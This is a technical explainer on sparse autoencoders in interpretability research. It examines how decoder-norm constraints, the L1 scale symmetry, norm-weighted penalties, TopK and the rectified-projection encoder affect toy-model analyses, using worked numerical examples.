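# Modelling assumptions in toy sparse autoencoder analyses: decoder normalisation and encoder nonlinearity

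## Sparse autoencoders and the toy models used to study them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by studying their internals, train SAEs in the hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can recognise. Nobody has the correct list for a language model, so researchers can't check the learned one against it. Much of what they believe about SAEs therefore comes from toy models, in which the experimenter makes artificial data from known directions and can then tell whether the autoencoder found them.

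Most analyses of these toy models simplify the autoencoder by fixing both the length of the vectors from which it rebuilds its input and the formula it uses to compute how strongly each vector is present.

### Activations, directions and superposition

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron. For a layer with 768 neurons, this list is a vector in 768 dimensions. An SAE must reconstruct this vector, called the input activation x. Interpreting x neuron by neuron often fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

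The alternative is to look for concepts in directions that cut across neurons. Word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, gave an early hint: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is roughly "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when every concept works this way. Concept i has a vector f_i, its true feature, and an input on which several concepts are present with strengths c_1, c_2 and so on has the activation

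x = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + …

with most strengths equal to zero on any one input.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more concepts than that has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which three concepts are represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t for that concept and −t/2 for each of the others. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly, whatever the value of t. But if all three concepts are present equally, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no concepts at all. Superposition therefore causes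 less error when concepts seldom occur together.

### The autoencoder and its loss

The basic SAE consists of two equations:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The hidden units are called latents. Latent i has an encoder vector e_i (a row of W_e), an encoder bias b_i and a decoder vector d_i (a column of W_d). Its code is z_i = max(0, e_i·x + b_i), and the reconstruction x̂ is the decoder bias b_d plus the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its code. A latent fires when its code is above zero. There are usually many more latents than input dimensions. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Many implementations subtract b_d from x before encoding, but this only shifts the required value of b_e.

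Training lowers the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + …)

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and the number λ sets how much error the training process will accept for a smaller sum of codes. What researchers actually want to keep small is L0, the number of latents that fire on an input. L0 jumps in whole steps and offers no slope for training to follow, so, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, L1 stands in for it. The substitute brings a bias with it. In their one-latent example the correct code is 1 and λ is 1, so the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 1/2. The latent fires on the right input at half the right strength. This is shrinkage.

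*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps only the k largest values on each input and so sets L0 directly. Recent work often starts from TopK. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses TopK by default, with k = 64 and four times as many latents as dimensions.

The two equations can be illustrated with two-dimensional inputs, two latents and no biases. The decoder vectors are d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), both of length one and with a cosine of 0.6 between them. The encoder vectors are e_1 = (1, −0.75) and e_2 = (0, 1.25). For the input x = (2, 0), the dot products are 2 and 0, so the codes are 2 and 0, and the reconstruction is 2·(1, 0) = (2, 0). The error is zero, L0 is 1, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2, all from the penalty. For the input (0, 1), the dot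 products are −0.75 and 1.25. ReLU turns the first into zero, so the reconstruction is 1.25·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.75, 1), with a squared error of about 0.56. Some error is unavoidable for this input because no non-negative combination of the two decoder vectors equals (0, 1).

### Where toy tests came from

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used synthetic data because the true features of real networks are unknown. Each synthetic feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the features into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and was trained to reconstruct them using the transpose of W, a bias and a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features at right angles when the data were dense. As the features became sparser, meaning more often zero, it stored more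 of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles.

That experiment studied the network itself, and training determined both the directions and the lengths of the feature vectors. Elhage and colleagues used the length of a feature's vector to measure whether the network represented the feature at all. In later SAE work, the experimenter instead fixes the directions and tests whether an autoencoder can recover them.

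Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the company Conjecture, made the first well-known attempt in the post *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They sampled true features from a sphere, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained an SAE with unit-length decoder vectors and an L1 penalty weighted by λ. To their slight surprise, the decoder vectors came out close to the true features, although the true features did not appear in the loss. This worked over almost a tenfold range of λ, and for dictionaries between one and eight times the size of the true one. They also found that when λ was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct its inputs well and still miss the true features. An Alignment Forum post, *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reproduced the result with open code. It summarises the original as finding that the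 method worked on simulated data but struggled on real models.

### The recipe

Toy studies have kept roughly the same steps since:

1. Choose the true features f_1, …, f_N, usually as random vectors of length one.
2. For each sample, draw at random which features fire.
3. Draw a strength for each feature that fires, or set every strength to 1.
4. Add up the firing features, weighted by strength, to get x.
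5. Train an autoencoder on the x vectors alone, then compare its encoder and decoder vectors with the true features.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

At the small end, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, used two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, firing with probabilities 0.25 and 0.2 and always at strength 1, and an SAE with a single latent. When the two fired independently, the latent matched the first feature cleanly. The decoder bias picked up the second feature at a strength of 0.2, which is that feature's average contribution to the data and so the best constant guess at it. (When the features are correlated the latent itself becomes a mixture,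 the effect that gives the paper its name.)

*SynthSAEBench* by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) is at the large end of these toy models, with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active per sample. Some features fire together more often than chance, and some can fire only when a more general parent feature does. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs trained on language models are presumably too narrow as well.

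Researchers agree less on how to score the comparison than on the steps before it. Conjecture took each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any decoder vector and averaged these values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso require one-to-one matching and use absolute cosine similarities. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) also matches one-to-one but keeps the sign, on the grounds that codes are never negative, so a decoder vector pointing in the opposite direction is a different feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a score for whether a latent fires on the same inputs as its true feature. Shi and colleagues point out that one study's mean cosine similarity and another's share of features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 do not measure the same recovery rate.

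None of these scores depends on decoder vector length. A decoder vector three times too long gets the same cosine as one of the right length, and the firing score depends only on whether a code is above zero. A toy study can therefore report excellent recovery without showing whether its assumption about lengths affected the result.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend toy tests as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE is very unlikely to work on a language model if it fails on sparse sums of directions, the case it was designed for. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, provided the toy data resemble real activations in whatever respect caused the failure. The argument gives much less support to successes, which, as Shi and colleagues note, establish recovery only for the generator that produced the data.

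### The two assumptions

The unit-norm constraint is the requirement that ‖d_i‖ = 1 for every latent i, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length.

The rectified projection is the encoder model z_i = max(0, e_i·x + b_i), in which each code depends on the input only through one dot product and does not depend on the other latents. Proofs and hand calculations often also set e_i = d_i and b_i = 0, so that the code is the rectified projection of the input onto the latent's decoder vector. TopK does not fit even the general form, because whether a latent keeps its value depends on the values of the other latents.

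"Unit norm" has at least three meanings in this literature, and papers do not always say which one they intend.

Unit length can describe the true features, as in step 1 of the recipe. On its own, this assumption places almost no restriction on the data, because a feature of length 3 firing at strength 1 contributes exactly what a feature of length 1 does at strength 3. It restricts the data more when combined with a rule for strengths. In the two-feature experiment of Chanin and colleagues, both features have length 1 and always fire at strength 1, so neither ever contributes a larger vector than the other. Real concepts may well contribute vectors of different sizes.

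Unit norm can be a constraint on the autoencoder's decoder vectors. The training code rescales each decoder vector to length one after every update. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes the usual refinement, which first removes the part of the gradient that would only change the vector's length. The standard reason for the constraint is that without it, training could avoid the L1 penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

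Normalisation can also refer to the inputs. Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the mean of its own coordinates, then divide the result by its length, so that every input has length one. This preprocessing discards information. For example, in a toy model where one feature fires alone, strengths of 1 and 3 would give identical inputs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* instead rescales every input with the same mean and standard deviation, computed once from a sample of activations. Long inputs therefore stay longer than short ones, and the constants can be folded into the SAE's weights after training, which is impossible when every input has its own divisor.

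The meanings are independent. In SynthSAEBench, for example, the true features have length one, while the inputs have an average length of 28. Constraining the decoder vectors to length one also does not constrain the encoder vectors. Naihin and Stambler (2026) observe in *Size Doesn't Matter* that, under this usual constraint, any scale belonging to a latent moves into its encoder vector, and that the dot product of the encoder vector and the input still grows with the input's length. Their variant also normalises the encoder vectors, and it learns how strongly a score depends on the input's length.

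### The trained encoder and the simplified one

An SAE with e_i = d_i has a tied encoder. Most SAEs trained on language models are untied. Gao and colleagues, for example, start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, but the two can differ from the first update onward. The simplified encoder used in the proofs is tied and usually has no bias. In one paper, Chanin and colleagues train an untied SAE on their two features, then analyse a single tied latent of length one so that they can plot the loss as a curve. They justify tying the encoder on the grounds that, with only one latent, nothing else interferes to make the encoder and decoder differ.

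This simplification introduces error even with two overlapping latents. If the decoder directions in the earlier two-dimensional example, d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), are also the true features, then the input (2, 0) contains only the first feature, at strength 2. The untied encoder gave the correct codes for this input. A tied encoder without biases gives codes of 2 and 1.2, because the input has a component along d_2. The second latent therefore fires even though its feature is absent, the reconstruction becomes (2.72, 0.96), and the squared error rises from 0 to 1.44.

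A bias of −1.2 on the second latent removes the false activation on this input, but it also keeps the latent off when the second concept occurs alone at strength 1, since 1 − 1.2 is negative. The bias therefore acts as a threshold, and raising that threshold reduces false activations but increases misses. Bricken and colleagues, who did include biases, report that the biases mattered a good deal to performance in toy models.

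A tied encoder without biases is exact if the decoder vectors are perpendicular and the inputs are non-negative sums of them. Many toy models, including the four-feature model in *A is for Absorption* (2024), use perpendicular true features, but this does not guarantee perpendicular decoder vectors. In that model, one trained decoder vector merges two of the true features, while another latent's encoder vector gains a negative component. A tied encoder cannot reproduce this arrangement.

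## Why decoder vectors are given a fixed length

The unit-norm constraint prevents training from reducing the L1 penalty just by shrinking the codes and lengthening the decoder vectors. Other remedies exist, and at least one has exactly the same minima.

### The scale symmetry

For any positive number c, ReLU(cu) = c·ReLU(u). Take one latent of an untied SAE and make three replacements:

e → c·e, b → c·b, d → d/c

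If a latent's encoder weights e and bias b are multiplied by c > 0 and its decoder vector d is divided by c, its code z becomes max(0, c·e·x + c·b) = cz on every input. Its contribution to the reconstruction is still cz·(d/c) = zd. L0 is also unchanged because the latent fires on the same inputs, but its contribution to the L1 penalty is multiplied by c.

The first latent of the earlier two-dimensional example shows the effect. The input is (2, 0) and λ is 0.1.

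| c | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Code | Reconstruction | L0 | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, −0.075) | (10, 0) | 0.2 | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | (0.001, −0.00075) | (1000, 0) | 0.002 | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.0002 |

With free decoder lengths, the loss therefore has no minimum. It only approaches a lower bound, the smallest achievable reconstruction error, which does not depend on λ. In the limit, the SAE is an ordinary autoencoder with no sparsity penalty, and Conjecture's SAEs missed true features even when λ was merely too low. Gradient descent can easily move towards this limit, because the slope of the loss with respect to log c is λ times the latent's average code, which is positive for any latent that ever fires.

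The problem is older than SAEs. *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (Evtimova and LeCun, 2021) describes it for sparse coding, which finds each input's code by numerical search instead of computing it with an encoder. According to the paper, if nothing bounds the decoder weights, they grow arbitrarily large in practice and the L1 norm of the codes collapses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives the same reason for normalising its decoder vectors.

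*A Sparsity-promoting Dictionary Model for Variational Autoencoders* (2022) gives a different reason, "to avoid scale ambiguity". Its decoder vectors stay fixed throughout training and could not have grown anyway, so unit length only sets the scale of the codes. In practical notes on training SAEs, Stevens similarly points out that unit-length decoder vectors make the codes of different latents comparable. A researcher can also set this scale after training by rescaling each latent once, but preventing the collapse requires something that acts during training.

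### Projecting back to length one

Bricken and colleagues kept the length fixed by projection. Let d be a decoder vector of length one and g the gradient of the loss with respect to it. A training step has three parts:

1. Remove the component of the gradient that is parallel to the decoder vector: g′ = g − (g·d)d.
2. Give g′ to the optimiser, usually Adam, and apply the update.
3. Divide the new decoder vector by its length.

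For d = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0), the dot product is 0.6, so g′ = (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to d. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves d to (0.536, 0.848), whose length is 1.003. The third part is still necessary because a step perpendicular to d always lands outside the unit circle.

Adam makes the drift larger. It divides a running average of each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so its update generally does not point along the gradient. On the first step, every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by about the full learning rate. In the example this gives (0.5, 0.9), which has a length of 1.03. AI Safety Foundation's *Linear layer with unit norm weights*, a documentation page for an SAE code library, gives Adam's momentum as the reason for renormalising after every step. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*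 instead normalises as part of preparing each gradient step, then normalises the decoder again after training and scales the encoder weights and biases to compensate.

Removing the parallel component is not redundant, even though renormalising would undo any change of length, because this component does not fade as training converges. Once the encoder has settled, making a latent's codes slightly larger reduces the error exactly as fast as it raises the penalty, so the average of g·d is −λ times the latent's average code. In the one-latent example used earlier to illustrate shrinkage, where λ is 1 and the best code is 1/2, g·d is −1/2. Because this is negative, gradient descent would still lengthen the vector at the optimum. Adam would include this component in its running averages, which would inflate its estimates of gradient size and so shorten the steps that change the vector's direction.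 According to AI Safety Foundation, Bricken and colleagues found that removing the component gave a "small but real" reduction in total loss compared with renormalising alone.

Sparse coding papers sometimes require only that the length be at most one, for example Jiang and de la Iglesia (2021), *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization*. With an L1 penalty, the decoder vector of any latent in use still has length exactly one when the loss is at a minimum, because lengthening a shorter vector and shrinking its codes would lower the loss.

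Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, still use this projection, renormalising the decoder vectors after every Adam update when they train SAEs on networks that solve differential equations. Without it, they write, there is a "three-way degeneracy" in which scale can sit in the encoder weights, the decoder vectors or the codes. To test a latent's causal role, they subtract a multiple of z_k·d_k from the network's activation, and they argue that this is only well defined if the codes carry the scale. That seems too strong, because scaling d_k up and z_k down by the same factor leaves their product unchanged. The constraint matters when someone interprets z_k by itself, for instance to say that one latent is more active than another.

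### Weighting the penalty by length

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team dropped the constraint and changed the penalty instead. The loss in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z_1‖d_1‖ + z_2‖d_2‖ + …)

The penalty now weights each code by the length of its decoder vector. The product z‖d‖ is the length of what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Rescaling multiplies z by c and divides ‖d‖ by c, so the product stays the same, and the norm-weighted penalty is 0.2 in all three rows of the table.

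The decoder vectors start in random directions, all with the same length, between 0.05 and 1, and the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. The team rescales the whole dataset by one constant so that the average input length is the square root of the input dimension. A given λ then has roughly the same effect for different language models. The team raises λ linearly from zero to its final value, 5 by default, over the first 5% of training, and uses Adam without weight decay.

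After training, the team folds the lengths into the encoder by dividing each latent's decoder vector by its length ‖d‖ and multiplying the latent's encoder vector and bias by ‖d‖. Folding the last row of the table, where the length is 1000, gives back the first row. This does not change the predictions, and it lets analysis code treat the decoder vectors as unit vectors.

Anthropic called the new treatment of norms the most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. With the earlier setup, large SAEs often ended up with a higher loss, many dead latents (latents that never fire) or many nearly identical ones. With the new setup, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the millions. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead (silent for 10 million samples), even though the team no longer reinitialised dead latents during training. The team had not tested every choice in the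 setup separately, so these results can't be attributed to the treatment of norms alone. It also asked readers to treat the update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

### Same minima, different paths

The constrained L1 loss and the norm-weighted loss have the same minima when the encoder is untied. The constrained L1 loss is defined only for decoder vectors of length one, while the norm-weighted loss is defined for vectors of any length.

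Wherever every decoder vector has length one, A and B are equal, because the extra factors ‖d_i‖ are all 1. Folding also leaves B unchanged, because it changes neither the reconstruction nor any product z_i‖d_i‖. Now take any parameters θ of the unconstrained autoencoder and fold them to get θ′. The decoder vectors of θ′ have length one, so

B(θ) = B(θ′) = A(θ′).

Every value that B takes is therefore a value that A takes at some permitted point. The converse holds because every point permitted under A is also permitted under B, so the two have the same lowest value. A constrained minimum of A is also a minimum of B, and folding any minimum of B gives a constrained minimum of A. The same holds for local minima, because B depends only on the folded parameters. A decoder vector of length zero cannot be folded, but its latent adds nothing to the reconstruction or the sparsity penalty, just like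 a unit-length latent that never fires.

The proof assumes that the encoder can rescale freely, that the activation function scales with its input, and that no other term in the loss depends on the decoder vectors' lengths. Under these assumptions, if changing the treatment of norms lowered the loss in Anthropic's results, the improvement must have come from how training moves through the parameters rather than from a better objective, because the best achievable loss was the same either way.

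Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length s. Compared with constrained training, one step of plain gradient descent changes the folded encoder vector s² times as much and turns the decoder direction 1/s² times as much. At a starting length of 0.1, the encoder therefore changes a hundred times more slowly and the decoder direction turns a hundred times faster. Adam cancels most of the dependence on gradient size, so the factors become about s and 1/s, and both differences shrink to about tenfold. Choosing the initial length therefore amounts to choosing separate learning rates for the encoder and the decoder.

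The norm-weighted loss does not favour any particular decoder length, so the final lengths depend on the initial weights and the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, ‖d‖² − ‖e‖² − b² stays constant for each latent, where d is its decoder vector, e its encoder vector and b its encoder bias.

The starting length also affects the first reconstruction. If the encoder begins as the transpose of a decoder with vectors of length 0.1, each latent initially contributes a hundredth of what it would with unit vectors, so thousands of overlapping latents add less error before training. Anthropic reported that the error at initialisation rises with the number of latents and thought that its initialisation needed improvement. The update has no comparison in which only the treatment of the norms differs, so it doesn't show how much each of these effects contributed.

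Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) changes the encoder's activation function to JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged, but keeps the decoder norm in the loss. The sparsity penalty is the sum of tanh(4z_i‖d_i‖), multiplied by a coefficient. A contribution of length 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum and a contribution of length 1 adds 0.999, so the sum approximately counts the latents that make substantial contributions. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, training could lower this penalty too by shrinking the codes. A second, much smaller term, which also includes ‖d_i‖, gives silent latents a gradient so that they can recover.

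Folding now has to rescale the threshold too. The formulas in the 2025 update, repeated from 2024, rescale the encoder weights and biases but leave out the threshold. A latent with a threshold of 0.1 fires when its value before the threshold is 0.15. If its decoder vector has length 0.5, folding reduces that value to 0.075, so the latent would no longer fire unless the threshold were also reduced to 0.05.

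The exact symmetry does not extend to the gradients either. A jump has no useful slope, so the training code approximates the threshold's gradient from inputs within a distance of 1 of the threshold. This window has the same width for every latent, whatever the length of its decoder vector, so the lengths again affect how training proceeds.

### Weight penalties and tied encoders

Evtimova and LeCun mention weight decay as another common remedy. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, which for plain gradient descent is the same as adding a penalty on their squares. Adding a term μ‖d‖² for each latent penalises long decoder vectors, so the loss has a minimum again, though not the same minimum as under unit norm.

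Let a be the average length of a latent's contribution over all inputs, including those on which it is silent, and let s be the length of its decoder vector. Its average code is a/s, so the two penalties add up to

λa/s + μs².

The reconstruction does not depend on s, so training can minimise this sum by setting s to the cube root of λa/(2μ). With λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.05, s is the cube root of a. For a feature that is present at strength 1 on every input, s is 1, and a small increase in its contribution raises the penalty by 0.1 per unit of length. If the feature is present at strength 1 on only one input in a thousand, s is 0.1 and the same increase raises the penalty by 1 per unit of length. Weight decay on the decoder therefore penalises rare features at a higher rate than common ones, while the unit-norm constraint and the norm-weighted penalty apply the same rate to both. In a toy model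 where features differ in frequency, switching between weight decay and either of the other two methods can change which features the SAE learns.

If the encoder is tied to the decoder and there is no bias, the reconstruction loss also keeps the decoder length close to one, because the encoder can no longer shrink while the decoder grows. Suppose the decoder vector is d = s·f, where f is a true feature of length one. An input t·f then gives a code of st and a reconstruction of s²t·f, which is correct only at s = 1. Adding an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 reduces the best length only slightly, to about 0.987 for t = 1.

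Even with tied encoder and decoder weights, longer decoder vectors can lower the L1 penalty without harming reconstruction if the encoder has a bias and each feature always fires at the same strength. For decoder length s, feature strength t and bias b, an active latent gives a reconstruction of length s²t + sb. If the feature occurs at several strengths, this equals t for all of them only when s = 1 and b = 0. But if the feature always fires at strength 1, as in many toy models, a decoder length of 10 and a bias of −9.9 give a code of 0.1 and a perfect reconstruction. The latent is zero when the feature is absent, and the L1 penalty is a tenth of its value at s = 1 and b = 0. Longer decoder vectors, with the bias adjusted to match, reduce it further.

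Cunningham and colleagues used an encoder with a bias, tied the encoder weights to the decoder's, and normalised the decoder vectors. They gave other reasons for tying: they expected the direction that detects a feature to be close to the direction that represents it, tying halved the memory the SAE needed, and it removed any doubt about which of the two directions to interpret. Tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs in a language model, but it somewhat reduced performance on activations from inside the network's MLP layers.

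### Autoencoders without an L1 penalty

TopK has no penalty on code size, so rescaling cannot cause the same collapse, but it can change which latents TopK selects. Suppose k = 1 and two latents with unit-length decoder vectors d_1 and d_2 have codes 3 and 2. TopK keeps the first latent, and the reconstruction is 3d_1. Doubling the second latent's encoder vector and bias and halving its decoder vector changes the codes to 3 and 4. TopK then keeps the second latent, and the reconstruction is 4·(d_2/2) = 2d_2. With ReLU alone, the same change would not affect the output.

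If every decoder vector has length one, each code equals the length of its latent's contribution, so TopK keeps the k longest contributions. These are the best ones to keep when the decoder vectors are perpendicular and each code equals the input's projection onto its decoder vector, because leaving out a latent then adds the square of its code to the squared error. In the example, keeping the code of 3 leaves a squared error of 4, while keeping the code of 2 leaves a squared error of 9. When the decoder vectors are not perpendicular, one latent can partly compensate for leaving out another, so the k longest contributions may not be the best set to keep.

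Under TopK, the equivalence proof therefore does not apply, and the unit-norm constraint limits what the autoencoder can compute. With free lengths, training can give a latent a high rank even when its contribution is short. The free version includes every constrained autoencoder as a special case, so its lowest possible error is no higher. Whether the extra freedom helps in practice has to be tested. Ranking latents by z‖d‖ instead of z would restore the symmetry, since both versions of the second latent in the example would get a rank value of 2.

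When Anthropic compared TopK SAEs with gated SAEs, in which a separate calculation decides whether a latent fires, it constrained the decoder norms for TopK but left them free for the gated SAEs. It gave no reason, but this is consistent with the calculation above. Both types reconstructed better than L1-trained SAEs at a comparable L0, and blind ratings of 100 latents showed no clear difference in interpretability. Since the activation function and the treatment of norms changed together, the comparison does not isolate the constraint's effect on TopK.

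Like TopK, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest codes across a whole batch of inputs, depends on how each latent is scaled. Rescaling every latent by the same factor is harmless under both rules because the order of the codes stays the same. Normalising the decoder after training, by folding the lengths of its vectors into the encoder, can change that order if the lengths differ. A TopK autoencoder trained with free norms may therefore give different outputs once its decoder is normalised.

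If each latent has its own threshold, the symmetry holds again, provided that the threshold is rescaled along with the latent. A latent with a value of 2 and a threshold of 1.5 fires, and it still fires after doubling, when its value is 4 and its threshold is 3. An L0 penalty doesn't change either, because it only counts the latents that fire. For an autoencoder with such thresholds and an L0 penalty, unit norm is therefore only a convention about units. If all latents share one fixed threshold, however, their relative scale again determines which of them fire.

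### Other ways to set the scale

Some models set the scale of the codes directly. Evtimova and LeCun add a penalty whenever the standard deviation of a code over a batch falls below a chosen floor. This stops the codes from shrinking towards zero, so the decoder needs no constraint. Linear decoders trained this way on handwritten digits and patches of natural images gave features and reconstructions comparable to those from normalised decoder vectors. Evtimova and LeCun mainly wanted to train decoders with several layers, for which it is not obvious what should have unit length.

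Jiang and de la Iglesia tested the unit-norm constraint in a model where the codes already had a preferred scale. In their sparse coding variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution for each code, and a training term keeps it close to a fixed Laplace distribution with scale 0.1. They trained the model on patches of natural images with 450 decoder vectors, with and without projecting them to unit length. The projection reduced the number of vectors in the noise-like group from 296 to 76, most of which encoded single pixels. The mean squared error was 0.00875 without the projection and 0.00769 with it.

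The failure here was the opposite of the L1 collapse, since the noisy decoder vectors were extremely short. Jiang and de la Iglesia suspected that a few vectors received most of the gradient and left the rest untrained. The random codes suggest a further explanation. A latent that carries no information still produces random values from the fixed distribution, and these add noise to the reconstruction unless its decoder vector is close to zero. A unit-length vector cannot shrink to reduce this noise, so there is more to gain in training from making the latent useful. The counts separate latents by whether the standard deviation of their codes exceeded 0.5, but the size of a code depends on the length of its decoder vector, so the cutoff is not quite comparable between the two models. The very short vectors do confirm that the latents below the cutoff contributed little in the unconstrained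 model.

The decoder can also be removed, and the question of scale then applies to the encoder. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) trains a single linear layer followed by ReLU and interprets each output z_j as a distance, with zero meaning a close match. The main loss is −log Σ exp(−z_j), which is low when at least one distance is small. It is lowest when every distance is zero on every input, in which case the outputs carry no information about the input. Training 64 latents on images of handwritten digits with this loss alone caused this collapse, and all 64 died.

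Oursland prevents this with a second term, −Σ log Var(z_j), which grows without limit as any latent's variance approaches zero. With this term, no latents died, but many became near copies of one another. Adding a third term that penalises correlations between latents reduced the measure of redundancy from 1,875 to 29.

These terms stop the outputs from shrinking to a constant, but not from growing. Multiplying all weights and biases by c leaves the correlations unchanged and lowers the variance term by 128·log c. As long as at least one distance is zero on each input, the main loss stays between −log 64 (about −4.2) and 0. Each doubling then lowers the total loss by about 89, although the latents encode nothing new.

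This could account for a result that Oursland does not explain. Across learning rates, Adam reached final losses from −745 to −1,420, while the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the outputs stayed between 92.9% and 93.5%. If the loss was computed as printed, −1,420 implies outputs with a typical standard deviation in the tens of thousands. The paper mentions an optional penalty on the encoder weights that would limit this growth, but the experiments do not use it.

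## Why the encoder is modelled as a rectified projection

The tied rectified projection is the best possible rule for computing the code of a single latent. It becomes an approximation when there are several latents with overlapping decoder vectors, and the error can be large.

### One latent

Take one latent whose decoder vector d has length one, and ignore the decoder bias. The best code for an input x is the z ≥ 0 that minimises the training loss on that input:

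‖x − zd‖² + λz = ‖x‖² − 2z(d·x) + z² + λz

The slope with respect to z is 2z − 2(d·x) + λ, which is zero at z = d·x − λ/2. If this value is negative, the loss rises over the whole range z ≥ 0, so the best permitted code is 0. Therefore

z = max(0, d·x − λ/2).

The dot product comes from the squared error, the maximum from the requirement that codes be non-negative, and the bias of −λ/2 from the L1 penalty. If d has length s, the best code is max(0, d·x − λ/2)/s², so unit length removes the divisor. The norm-weighted penalty gives the unit-length formula for the length of the latent's contribution, z‖d‖, with d replaced by the unit vector in its direction. *Deeply-Sparse Signal rePresentations (DS²P)* (2018) derives the one-dimensional version and subtracts λ instead of λ/2. The difference is only a convention, since many papers put ½ in front of the squared error.

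The derivation treats each input separately, but an SAE uses one encoder for all inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, meaning that one learned function replaces a separate search for each input. The resulting increase in loss, called the amortisation gap, is zero only if the encoder can return the best code for every input. With a single latent, the encoder can do this by setting e = d and b = −λ/2.

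### Shrinkage

If the input is a true feature at strength g, so that x = g·d, the best code is max(0, g − λ/2). For g = 2 and λ = 1, the loss is (2 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 1.5. The penalty subtracts λ/2 from every code that stays positive, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 loses 5%, a feature of strength 1 loses half, and a feature of strength 0.4 gets a code of 0.

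Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derive this for a feature that is present with probability p. The probability drops out of the answer, because inputs without the feature contribute nothing to the loss. Their loss divides the squared error by the input dimension, so the amount subtracted is λ/2 times that dimension. For the λ of 0.002 and the 512 dimensions in their experiments, this is 0.512. They compare the effect to the Lasso, a regression method in which an L1 penalty both selects variables and shrinks their coefficients. (The next section covers measured shrinkage and its remedies.)

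Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the encoder's output both detects whether a feature is present and estimates its strength. In the one-latent formula, subtracting λ/2 helps detection by keeping the latent off when the projection is small, but it also lowers every code that stays above zero.

### Leaving out the bias

Setting b = 0 gives the one-latent formula for λ = 0. The code then has no shrinkage, but the latent fires on every input with any positive projection onto d.

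An SAE trained with an L1 penalty but no encoder bias can't subtract a constant from its codes, but it still shrinks them by shortening the encoder vector, which multiplies every code by the same factor. Suppose a feature occurs equally often at strengths 1 and 3, and λ = 1. The best factor is 0.8, which gives codes of 0.8 and 2.4. With a bias, the best codes are 0.5 and 2.5, which lowers the average loss from 1.80 to 1.75.

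If the feature always fires at strength 1, an encoder vector of length 0.5 without a bias gives the same code as a vector of length 1 with a bias of −0.5. Proportional shrinkage and constant shrinkage are therefore indistinguishable in a toy model with fixed strengths.

### Allowing negative codes

Without the non-negativity requirement, the best code for one latent is

sign(d·x) · max(0, |d·x| − λ/2),

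a function known as soft thresholding. With λ = 1, a projection of −2 gives a code of −1.5, and any projection between −0.5 and 0.5 gives zero.

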